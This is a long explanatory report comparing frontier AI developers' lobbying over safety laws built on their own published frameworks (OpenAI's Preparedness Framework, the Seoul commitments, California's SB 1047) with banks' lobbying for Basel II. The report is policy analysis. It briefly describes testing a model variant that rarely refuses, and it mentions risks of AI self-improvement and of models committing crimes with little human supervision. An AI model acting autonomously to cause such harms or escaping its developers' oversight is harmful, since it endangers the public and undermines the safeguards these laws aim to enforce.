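# Frontier AI developers' lobbying for safety laws built on their own published frameworks, compared with banks and Basel II

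## Safety frameworks and the ways a law can use them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024 they and their trade associations have lobbied over the laws that govern these models in California, New York and the European Union, and more recently in Illinois and Washington. Several companies asked for a law that requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety policies but leaves most of the content to them. Others opposed state laws altogether, or asked that compliance with one regime count as compliance with another.

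Banks made a similar request between 1993 and 2004, when they pressed regulators to let a bank's own risk measurements determine how much capital it must hold against losses. Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, largely granted this request. The banks called the rules they wanted "risk-sensitive", while AI developers call theirs "adaptive". The similarity is worth testing because Basel II has a track record and the AI laws so far have almost none.

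### What a safety framework contains

These campaigns centre on the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it tests models for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies when a model crosses a stated threshold. A framework normally has four parts: capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and a rule for deciding on release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has all four in some detail.

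OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). To join that list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI chose those criteria and removed persuasion from the list under them in 2025.

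Each category in OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis without a person once connected to laboratory equipment. In its May 2025 report on activating stronger safeguards, Anthropic similarly asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only OpenAI's wording includes the 2021 baseline.

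OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They check whether a model gives useful information, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and whether it can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. They run automated tests first, and each test has a score set in advance as a warning sign. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to draw out dangerous answers, can follow. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

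OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints. The group considers a high score together with all the other evidence. If it finds that the model has crossed the High threshold, the model also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse, monitoring use, and limiting access to customers whom the company has reason to trust. OpenAI may not release a High model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard it does not quantify. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the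 board can reverse it.

The rule for a Critical model is stricter, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

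The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so adds no meaningful risk overall, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This is a reasonable term for a company to set itself, but a legislature that makes such documents binding has to decide whether to keep it.

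### From voluntary policies to the Seoul commitments

METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, first proposed policies of this kind, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits it with the idea. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it described as a living document.

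On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, assess whether a model has breached them, and explain how it will keep risks below them. In the extreme case, a company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

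The companies kept a good deal of discretion. They define the thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as their home governments, and may change their approach if they explain why in public. They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all". The text names no body to judge whether a company has kept its word and includes no penalty if it has not. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes differing reactions. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

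### Five ways for a law to control the risk

Governments had several options besides writing the voluntary practice into law. A year before the Seoul summit, Anderljung and colleagues listed some of them in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023): certification against safety standards, a supervisory authority with enforcement powers, and licences to deploy or even develop a frontier model.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, part of an older literature on food, chemicals and pollution, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. A technology-based rule tells the firm what equipment or method to use. A performance-based rule sets the result and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan to address them, which it may or may not have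 to follow. They treat compulsory disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to change how managers behave. Under liability, by contrast, the firm pays only after harm has occurred.

Applied to one risk, that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, these approaches would lead to quite different laws.

| Approach | What a developer would have to do | What the state would have to be able to do |
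|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measures | Run a named test on each new model, in a version that does not refuse, and install named safeguards | Pick a good test, and replace it as models change |
| Required outcome | Release no model that gives a novice more than a stated amount of help | Measure that help reliably |
| Management process | Write down its own threshold, tests and safeguards for this risk, then follow them | Judge whether the document is serious and whether staff follow it |
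| Disclosure | Publish its test results and safeguards | Detect false or empty statements |
| Liability after harm | Nothing in advance; pay if the model contributed to an attack and the developer took too little care | Prove in court what the model contributed |

A framework-based law combines a management process with disclosure. In the debate over AI laws, "prescriptive" covers both prescribed measures and required outcomes.

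Coglianese and Lazer argue that the state can require a result in sectors where it can easily measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, and can prescribe a method where firms work alike and the technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds.

Frontier AI looks like such a sector, though less clearly than developers sometimes suggest. The firms are few and their methods have much in common, so the risk of requiring a fixed method comes from change over time rather than from differences between firms. Nobody wants to measure safety by counting attacks, so a law would need a proxy, and OpenAI's five-stage test is a candidate. If tests of that kind predict real danger well, a law could feasibly require an outcome, and the argument for leaving thresholds to developers weakens. Under its own criteria, OpenAI puts only risks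 that it can measure on its tracked list.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments start with high-level principles, because specific rules go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but also that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators know too little. They therefore want regulators and third parties to oversee compliance closely and governments to build up expertise urgently, and they expect the regime to become more rule-based over time. A law that adopted only the flexibility would omit the safeguards the proposal relies on to keep developers honest.

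### Why a firm might plan well or badly

Coglianese and Lazer set out the incentives in a small model. Let C be the cost of planning, M the firm's net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(M) the value of M the firm expects before planning. Without a law, the firm plans if E(M) − C is positive, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. This gives four cases.

- If both are positive, the state need not intervene.
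- If E(M) − C is negative but M would be positive, the state need only compel planning.
- If the firm plans willingly but M proves negative, the state must compel it to carry out the plan.
- If both are negative, the state must compel both, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the commonest situation.

With an expected penalty P for abandoning a plan, the firm now goes ahead at the second decision as long as its loss from doing so is smaller than P.

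By its own account, Anthropic fits the case of a willing planner. In a December 2025 post on SB 53, California's law on frontier models, it said the law made compulsory what responsible developers already did and would stop them from quietly dropping their commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". In the model's terms, the penalty is there in case M later turns negative.

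A firm that knows the state will make it carry out its plan expects to gain less from planning, so it may plan less or conceal findings that would be expensive to act on. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a law requiring firms to carry out their plans also needs at least some requirements for the planning. Similarly, an AI developer that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise little unless the law sets a minimum for what its framework must contain.

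Developers have since separated the documents on their legal duties from their broader safety policies. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI (2026) did much the same on 28 May 2026, when it published a document on its legal duties in addition to its Preparedness Framework. There are innocent reasons for this, since a company may want to go further than the law without making every ambition a legal risk. But the ambitious policy and the enforceable one can then diverge.

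### Who writes, who checks, and when the state may act

Laws that require "a plan" can differ greatly in strength. Most of the difference comes from who writes the plan, who checks it, and when the state may act.

**Who writes the content.** Since 1996, American meat and poultry processors have worked under the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points system. Each firm identifies the points in its process where contamination could occur and sets its own limits there. The regulator prescribes the steps of the analysis and offers non-binding guides, but does not choose the limits. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers also write their own frameworks, but officials and independent experts have specified far more of the content. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025), who works at the EU's AI Office, points to the Code's templates, timelines and lists of risks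 to test.

Safety rules differ in who checks a company's plan. Food inspectors can read a processor's plan and records and take their own samples, though the firm doesn't need approval before it starts. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals require a compliance audit every three years, and environmental inspectors may arrive unannounced to see whether a plant follows its plan. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner must certify each factory's plan for using fewer toxic chemicals. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies mainly on the company's own Safety Advisory Group. The company uses outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testing is "available and feasible".

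The Massachusetts law is the mildest of these examples. A factory must write a plan but need not follow it, and the public never sees it. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms reported it themselves and one small project was enough to count. Coglianese and Nash judged in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can yield positive results, but that these are too small or unreliable for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

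Other laws let the state act sooner or with more force. A food processor breaks the law if its plan falls short of the government's requirements, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. A licensing system would let the state stop a model before release. As Anthropic noted when it endorsed SB 53, the bill imposes monetary penalties on developers that break the commitments in their own frameworks, so the state can act before any catastrophe. Developers disagreed about this power, called pre-harm enforcement, from the start. In 2024 Anthropic proposed letting developers decide what their frameworks contain and making them liable if a weak one contributed to a catastrophe.

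## 1993 to 2004: banks ask for risk-sensitive capital rules

Bank capital rules are closer to a required outcome than to a safety framework. They set the minimum capital a bank must hold for a given amount of risk and largely let the bank decide how to run its lending. From 1993, the largest banks asked to measure that risk themselves.

Capital is mostly shareholders' money. Banks fund most of their lending with deposits and other debt, but shareholders lose first when loans go bad, so capital protects depositors and ultimately taxpayers. Banks generally want to hold less of it. Ranjit Lall explains in *From failure to failure* (2012) that shareholders' money costs a bank more than debt does, largely because debt has tax advantages and implicit government guarantees. For the biggest banks, a tiny cut in the requirement can be worth billions of dollars. Banks that argued for more accurate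 rules therefore often stood to gain from lower requirements too, and the two motives are hard to tell apart in much of what follows.

### The flat 8% rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main industrial countries, agreed the first international capital standard in 1988. Under this agreement, now known as Basel I, a bank had to hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The weight depended on the type of borrower. Government bonds, for example, had a weight of 0% and needed no capital. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital, whether the company was very safe or close to bankruptcy.

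Suppose a loan to a very safe company earns a bank 40 cents a year after costs and expected losses, and a loan to a shaky company earns $1.20. If each needs $8 of capital, the safe loan returns 5% on that capital and the shaky one 15%. The bank therefore has a reason to make the shaky loan and to sell or avoid the safe one. Lall describes banks doing this within each of the 1988 categories. Banks also moved loans off their balance sheets through securitisation, packaging loans together and selling claims on them to investors.

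Supervisors saw the problem as well. Hall (2004), in *Basel II*, gives these manoeuvres, known as "regulatory capital arbitrage", as one reason the Committee wanted to replace the 1988 accord. Banks objected that the accord required too much capital for safe loans, while supervisors worried that it required too little for risky ones and that capital in the banking system, which had risen in the early 1990s, was falling again. Finer risk weights would answer both complaints, but the two sides never really agreed on whether total capital should go down.

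### Market risk: the Committee accepts the banks' models

The banks won their first concession on market risk, the risk of losses on bonds, currencies and derivatives when prices move. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard method that would set the capital required for each holding based on features such as its maturity, credit rating and type of borrower. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large American and European banks, objected that the proposal ignored the most "sophisticated" techniques banks already used.

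The technique, called value-at-risk modeling, uses past price movements to estimate how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. If a bank's one-day figure at 99% confidence is $10 million, the bank can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

According to Lall, the Committee was reluctant to consider these models until it began an informal dialogue with the IIF. He traces the dialogue to a social occasion in March 1995, when the Committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa of the Bank of Italy, and the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, agreed to hold confidential discussions. In April the Committee published a proposal to accept the models. The timing suggests that the talks influenced the proposal, but the Committee must have been considering models before the two men met, because the April document already reported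 a test in which different banks' models had been run on the same trading book.

The results of that test were awkward for the banks' case because the models produced widely different capital charges for the same trading book, even after the Committee had allowed for the apparent causes of the differences. The Committee still accepted the models, but added conditions to address its doubts.

The final amendment, in 1996, let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate losses over ten trading days at 99% confidence, and the bank had to hold roughly three times that estimate in capital. For the bank in the example above, a one-day figure of $10 million becomes about $32 million over ten days, so it would need about $95 million of capital. The bank also had to compare its daily results with the model's predictions over the last 250 trading days, a check called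 backtesting. With a sound model, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of those days. Up to four such days carried no penalty, but the multiplier began to rise at the fifth and reached four at the tenth. At that level, this bank would need about $126 million.

Backtesting could show supervisors within a year that a bank was understating its risk, because a trading portfolio produces a result every day. When banks asked for the same treatment for credit risk, supervisors had far less data to check their figures against. Borrowers who default have usually repaid until that year, and a bank may see a severe recession only once in a decade or more.

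### Credit risk: banks ask for models and get ratings

The IIF was lobbying for greater recognition of banks' own credit-risk measurements by November 1997. In 1998 both the IIF and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents derivatives dealers, published papers that argued for using banks' own credit models to set capital. Such a model estimates losses on a whole portfolio, taking into account how likely borrowers are to default at the same time. A bank that spread its loans across many industries and countries could therefore hold less capital than one whose loans were concentrated.

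The Committee refused. Daniel Tarullo (2006), in *New Basel Capital Accord*, told the US Senate's banking committee that the reasons were unreliable data and the difficulty of validating the models. Tarullo, then a law professor at Georgetown and later a governor of the Federal Reserve, thought the refusal quite proper.

A more modest idea survived, which was that the Committee could write its own formula and use the grades large banks already gave their borrowers as inputs. Supervisors had doubts about this too. At the September 1998 conference where the Committee announced its plans to revise Basel I, economists from the Bank of England said that internal ratings lacked transparency and faced "significant hurdles". A study by two Federal Reserve economists found the rating systems of large American banks much less advanced than previously assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper,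 published in June 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs and relied mainly on ratings from outside agencies.

The IIF then stepped up its campaign, publishing a report with ISDA in February 2000 on the robustness of banks' credit models. The IIF's chairman, Sir John Bond, called publicly for rules "bringing individual banks' capital requirements more in line with actual risks". By Lall's account, every member of the Committee had been persuaded by mid-2000, and its working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF on how to build internal ratings into the new accord. The second consultation paper, in January 2001, set out the approach in detail.

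At this stage, America's Community Bankers, an association of local lenders, complained that the accord would benefit only the most complex international banks. The Reserve Bank of India expected capital charges to rise significantly for banks in developing countries, which could not qualify to use their own ratings. The accord kept the internal ratings approach despite these objections.

Large banks won other changes in the same period. In September 2001, ISDA persuaded the Committee to drop a proposed charge on credit derivatives. The first consultation paper gave the safest, AAA-rated slices of a securitisation a risk weight of 20%, or $1.60 of capital per $100. After the IIF and the European Securitisation Forum complained that later proposals were still too strict, the weight for banks with advanced internal ratings fell in steps to 7%, or 56 cents per $100, by 2004.

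The Committee published its third consultation paper in April 2003. *Basel under threat* (Institutional Investor) reported that John Hawke, the US Comptroller of the Currency, told senators that supervisors were far from sure the draft would work as intended, and vowed to block a final agreement unless he was satisfied with it. Banks objected that the draft required them to hold capital against the losses they expected in a normal year, which they already covered through interest rates and provisions. The Committee changed the formula to cover only unexpected losses. The G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorsed the final text on 26 June 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) release *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004).

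### One loan under the two accords

The new accord, Basel II, offered banks three ways to calculate the capital they had to hold against credit risk. Under the standardised approach, the risk weight depended on a rating from an outside agency. Under the foundation version of the internal ratings approach, the bank estimated each borrower's probability of default and the supervisor supplied the other inputs. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at the time.

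The foundation calculation for a corporate loan has four steps. The bank first estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year. A formula then converts this into the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The bank subtracts its original estimate, which leaves the unexpected defaults. Finally, it multiplies the result by the share of the loan it would lose in a default, which supervisors set at 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan, and by an adjustment for the loan's maturity.

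The table applies these steps to a $100 loan with a maturity of 2.5 years. The Committee assumed the same maturity in its table of examples, which is annexed to the accord and reprinted in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The very safe borrower has a default probability of 0.03%, the lowest a bank may use for a company, and the middling borrower has a probability of 1%.

| Step | Very safe borrower | Middling borrower |
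|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate of default within a year | 0.03% | 1% |
| Default rate in a one-in-a-thousand bad year | 1.38% | 14.03% |
| Unexpected part | 1.35% | 13.03% |
| After applying the 45% loss | 0.61% | 5.86% |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.91 | × 1.26 |
| **Capital under internal ratings** | **$1.16** | **$7.39** |
| Capital under Basel I | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Capital under the standardised approach, if rated AA and BB | $1.60 | $8.00 |

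The risk weight falls from 100% to about 14% for the very safe borrower and to 92% for the medium-risk one. The capital requirement exceeds the old $8 only when the probability of default reaches about 1.3%.

Most of the reduction for the safe borrower comes from using an outside agency's rating, which lowers the required capital from $8.00 to $1.60 under the standardised approach. The Committee could therefore make capital vary with risk without relying on banks to measure it, at least where a rating existed. Many companies had no rating, and the standardised approach normally gave them all a risk weight of 100%. The banks' case was stronger for these companies, because the lender's own records were often the best information available.

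The example also shows how much the capital requirement depends on an estimate that outsiders can hardly check. If the bank put the middling borrower's probability of default at 0.5% instead of 1%, the required capital would fall by about a quarter, from $7.39 to $5.57. Among 200 such borrowers, one would default in an average year at the lower estimate and two at the higher. A supervisor would need many years of records to tell which estimate was right, and by then the mix of borrowers would probably have changed.

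### What supervisors granted, refused and added

The Basel Committee adopted much of the banks' reasoning. In its introduction, *Basel II* (2004) gives "significantly more risk-sensitive capital requirements" as an aim. It describes the greater use of banks' own assessments as a significant innovation, and says the framework must evolve so that it "keeps pace with market developments and advances in risk management practices". Banks had made much the same point in 1993, when they complained that the Committee's standard method ignored techniques already in use.

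The main request the Committee refused was to let banks use credit models to set required capital. The 2004 text "stops short" of allowing this, though the Committee adds that further steps in that direction are foreseeable if banks can settle concerns about reliability, comparability, validation and fair competition. In practice, the refusal affected how the formula treats borrowers that fail together. Banks wanted to estimate these correlations themselves, but the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* confirms that supervisors estimate them. The Committee also kept the capital requirement at 8% of risk-weighted assets.

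A bank needed its supervisor's "explicit approval" to use internal ratings, in the words of a later BIS edition of the accord. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004) contains many pages of conditions for approval, covering the design of the rating system, documentation, audit and the validation of estimates. A bank had to use at least seven grades for borrowers that had not defaulted and base its estimates of default on at least five years of data. It also had to use the ratings in its own lending decisions, so that it could not keep a separate set for its supervisor.

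Supervisors also had ways to limit how far capital could fall. In 2004 the Committee estimated that it would need to multiply all requirements under the internal ratings approach by 1.06, which would bring the two loans in the example to $1.22 and $7.83. Banks using the most advanced methods had to wait an extra year, until the end of 2007, so that supervisors could run further studies or compare the old and new calculations side by side. A bank's total requirement could not fall below 90% of the Basel I level in the first year after that, or 80% in the second. Countries could still set higher minimums or add a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total borrowing whatever its measured risk.

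The Committee gave ground on the overall level of capital. In 1999 it had said that the new accord should "at least maintain" the current level. By 2004 its objective was to "broadly maintain" that level while offering banks lower requirements as an incentive to adopt the advanced methods. A representative of the UK's Financial Services Authority had suggested in 2000 that the original commitment might be dropped, because more regulators wanted a large number of banks to qualify for internal ratings. Lall cites two later impact studies. In one, minimum requirements for American banks using the advanced approach would fall by 15.5% on average. In the other, the reduction reached 26.7% for some banks, while requirements for those on the standardised approach would rise by 1.7%.

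### How much did the banks' lobbying matter?

Lall regards Basel II as a case of regulatory capture and attributes this to timing. He argues that a proposal becomes hard to drop once regulators and banks have invested in it, so whoever arrives first has the most influence. Large banks arrived first because they knew the regulators. The IIF's co-founders included a former chairman of the Committee, and William McDonough, who chaired it from 1998 to 2003, was a close friend of Dallara's. The Committee met in private and kept no public record of whom it consulted, and legislatures could not easily scrutinise such technical rules. An officer of an American community banks' association told Lall that by the time it got involved, the modelling approach was "already set in stone".

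Tarullo, however, told the Senate that the large banks as a group had not advocated the advanced internal ratings approach. They had wanted to use their own models, but the Committee had built its own and planned to impose it on them. For three years banks criticised each version, often severely, and the Committee made numerous changes, some of them major. The banks began to favour the approach only when these changes seemed likely to reduce their capital requirements substantially.

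Lall and Tarullo disagree partly because they define success differently. Lall records that the IIF asked the Committee to recognize banks' internal models, and counts its acceptance of internal ratings as a win for the industry, though this partly refused the original request. They also disagree about the facts. Lall says the credit-risk approaches saw only minor changes between 2001 and 2004, while Tarullo describes a Committee on the defensive, and the Committee itself listed several significant changes made after April 2003. If much of the substance was still open after 2001, lobbying first mattered less than Lall suggests, though mostly the same banks were still involved.

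In 2006 the US banking agencies proposed floors that, over three years, would stop any bank's capital from falling below 95%, then 90%, then 85% of the level under the general rules. Four of the largest American banks then asked to use the standardised approach instead of the advanced one. According to Tarullo, the floors had ended their hopes of large capital reductions, and they would have had to pay for a regulatory system while still running their own models for business purposes. This suggests the prospect of lower capital had attracted them to the advanced approach. They may still have been sincere in arguing for risk sensitivity, since they had never wanted the Committee's version of it.

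Lall claims that domestic politics could not check the Committee. He is arguing against explanations that treat Basel II as a bargain governments had to sell at home, and he counts Tarullo's *Banking on Basel* among them. His claim has some merit for the negotiations in Basel, but it fits the American adoption less well. Congress held hearings before the United States adopted the accord, and the agencies added their floors. Goldbach, who studied the influence of nine groups on the agreement, notes that the country applied only selected rules to selected banks.

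Kevin Young's *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012) uses archives and interviews with participants to challenge the idea of capture. It found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but that access "did not always translate into influence", and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), found that lobbyists' success depended on a fragile combination of conditions and was strongly affected by conflict between businesses. Lall's evidence of contact and friendship therefore cannot settle whether lobbyists captured the Committee. He is more persuasive where the Committee published a proposal, a particular group objected, and the Committee withdrew or weakened it, as with the charge on credit derivatives and the weights for securitisations.

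Goldbach counted how often each participant's positions ended up in the agreement. Internationally active banks succeeded on 17 positions and failed on 26, a success rate of about 40%. The Committee succeeded on 28 and failed on 17, and American regulators succeeded on 18 and failed on 18. These figures fit Young's account better than Lall's, but they give a small drafting point the same weight as a change worth billions of dollars. A bank that lost most of its arguments but won the one over internal ratings might have been satisfied. Goldbach himself finds that coalitions of national politicians and firms, and of international banks and regulators, shaped the accord at the same time.

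Evidence from inside the Committee suggests more influence than the count does. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records and public speeches to reconstruct the positions of banks and regulators on Basel II and its successor, Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where together they held more of the market. The effect came mainly from regulators who had previously worked at large banks. Regulators and their largest banks may sometimes have agreed for other reasons, such as a shared view of the national interest, but that does not easily explain this pattern.

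## 2024: the developers' letters on California's SB 1047

The lobbying over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, is easier to trace than the banks' private talks with the Basel Committee. Several companies made their demands in letters that became public, and the legislature published each draft of the bill, so anyone can compare a company's request with the draft from a few weeks later.

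Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The developers wrote the letters discussed here in the following months, when the bill was in the Assembly, the lower house.

### What the bill required in July

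As amended on 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, if the damage was on the same scale.

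Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the bill's name for a safety framework. The SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty, but did not say how much was enough. The developer also had to name specific tests, state which results would be good enough, and describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. It had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and its SSP had to state when it would do so.

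SB 1047 was stricter than a framework-based law. The developer wrote its own safety and security protocol, but it could not release a model that still carried an unreasonable risk, even if it had followed the protocol fully. The bill therefore required both a management process and an outcome, and left regulators and courts to work out what the outcome meant.

A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and standards that developers had to consider. Each year a senior executive would have certified compliance to the Division under penalty of perjury, and the company would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The privacy committee of the California State Assembly had proposed third-party audits in June. The draft before July's would have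 barred developers, from 2028, from releasing a model without a certificate from an accredited auditor, which was close to a licensing requirement. The July draft dropped the certificate but kept the audit.

The Attorney General could sue over any breach, even one that hurt nobody. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later breaches. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first breach and $30 million for a later one. Courts could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model only if it had already done harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identity and publish uniform prices.

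### Anthropic's proposal to replace enforcement with liability

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the Assembly made all the changes listed in the letter.

Anthropic accepted the bill's premise, writing that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that the bill's safety and security protocols (SSPs) resembled the frameworks several developers had already adopted. It had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and thought the burden was reasonable for any company that could spend $100 million training a model. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core," the principle that companies should have a plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work.

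1. A developer of a model costing more than $100 million must write and publish an SSP, but the state does not prescribe or enforce its content.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state acts only to make sure that companies publish their SSPs and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. If a catastrophe occurs, and an SSP that fell short of best practices or relevant standards materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else partly caused the event.

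The third part is central to the deterrence model. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can train its system to refuse destructive requests, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to investigate how people might misuse the system and to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law, under which people sue for harm. An SSP would record what each company regarded as reasonable care.

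Anthropic's main reason for leaving the content of safety policies to companies was that the science was too young. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting their own policy, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. Anthropic argued that the state would therefore face a substantial risk of being wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. This first-hand evidence suggests that legislators might well do worse, since the people who know the models best could not write a clear policy in several months. It also gives the public little reason to assume that a company's unsupervised policy is sound.

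Anthropic also objected that the Division would have a broad and vague mandate without firsthand experience of developing frontier models, and that its opinions or political agenda might harm start-ups. These objections could apply to nearly any new regulator. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build the missing expertise, but Anthropic's plan would have abolished the body most likely to acquire it.

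The company's third argument was that SSPs were "wet clay" and that overly prescriptive rules could lock in poor practices for the long term. It also objected to the testing rules as impractical. Training can last several months, so a developer cannot say in advance exactly which tests it will run at the end. The legislature accepted this objection in August.

The proposal is ambiguous about when the state can act before harm occurs. According to its summary, the state does not enforce the contents of the SSP and can act before harm only against secrecy and false statements. According to its detailed list of changes, the state can also act if a company fails to "implement" its SSP or if a catastrophic risk is imminent. Under the detailed list, the state could therefore sue a company that openly ignores its own SSP, but under the summary it would have to wait for harm, because the company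 has misrepresented nothing. The detailed version is closer to SB 53, the law California passed in 2025.

Anthropic thought one advantage of deterrence was that people who honestly doubt catastrophic risks could choose not to guard against them, "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Deterrence also depends on how likely a company thinks a disaster is, so it would have least effect on the developers who take the risk least seriously.

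A developer may also be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. The bill's critical harms began at mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and a much larger event could cost more than the developer is worth. Capital rules address the same problem in banks. The proposal also measures an SSP against "best practices or relevant standards", which the developers would mostly have set. If they all wrote weak SSPs, an injured person would find it hard to show that one of them fell short.

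### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, after the Appropriations Committee passed the bill. The table compares the July text, Anthropic's requests and the version the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

| Subject | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the SSP | "Reasonable assurance" | No standard in advance; quality counts after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the SSP's quality as one factor |
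| Suits over safety duties | Penalties for any breach | Before harm, only for a missing or unimplemented SSP, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties only for breaches that cause harm or imminent risk; injunctions possible for any breach |
| Regulator | New Division under a five-member board | Abolish the Division; an existing agency may raise the threshold for covered models | Division abolished; an existing agency issues guidance and binding rules for auditors; board of nine |
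| Audits | Every year from 2028 | Not mentioned | Every year from 2026 |
| Access to the SSP | Copy to the Division | Publish a redacted version | Publish a redacted version; Attorney General may see the rest |
| Compliance reports | Under penalty of perjury | Remove references to perjury | Signed statement, without the perjury clause |
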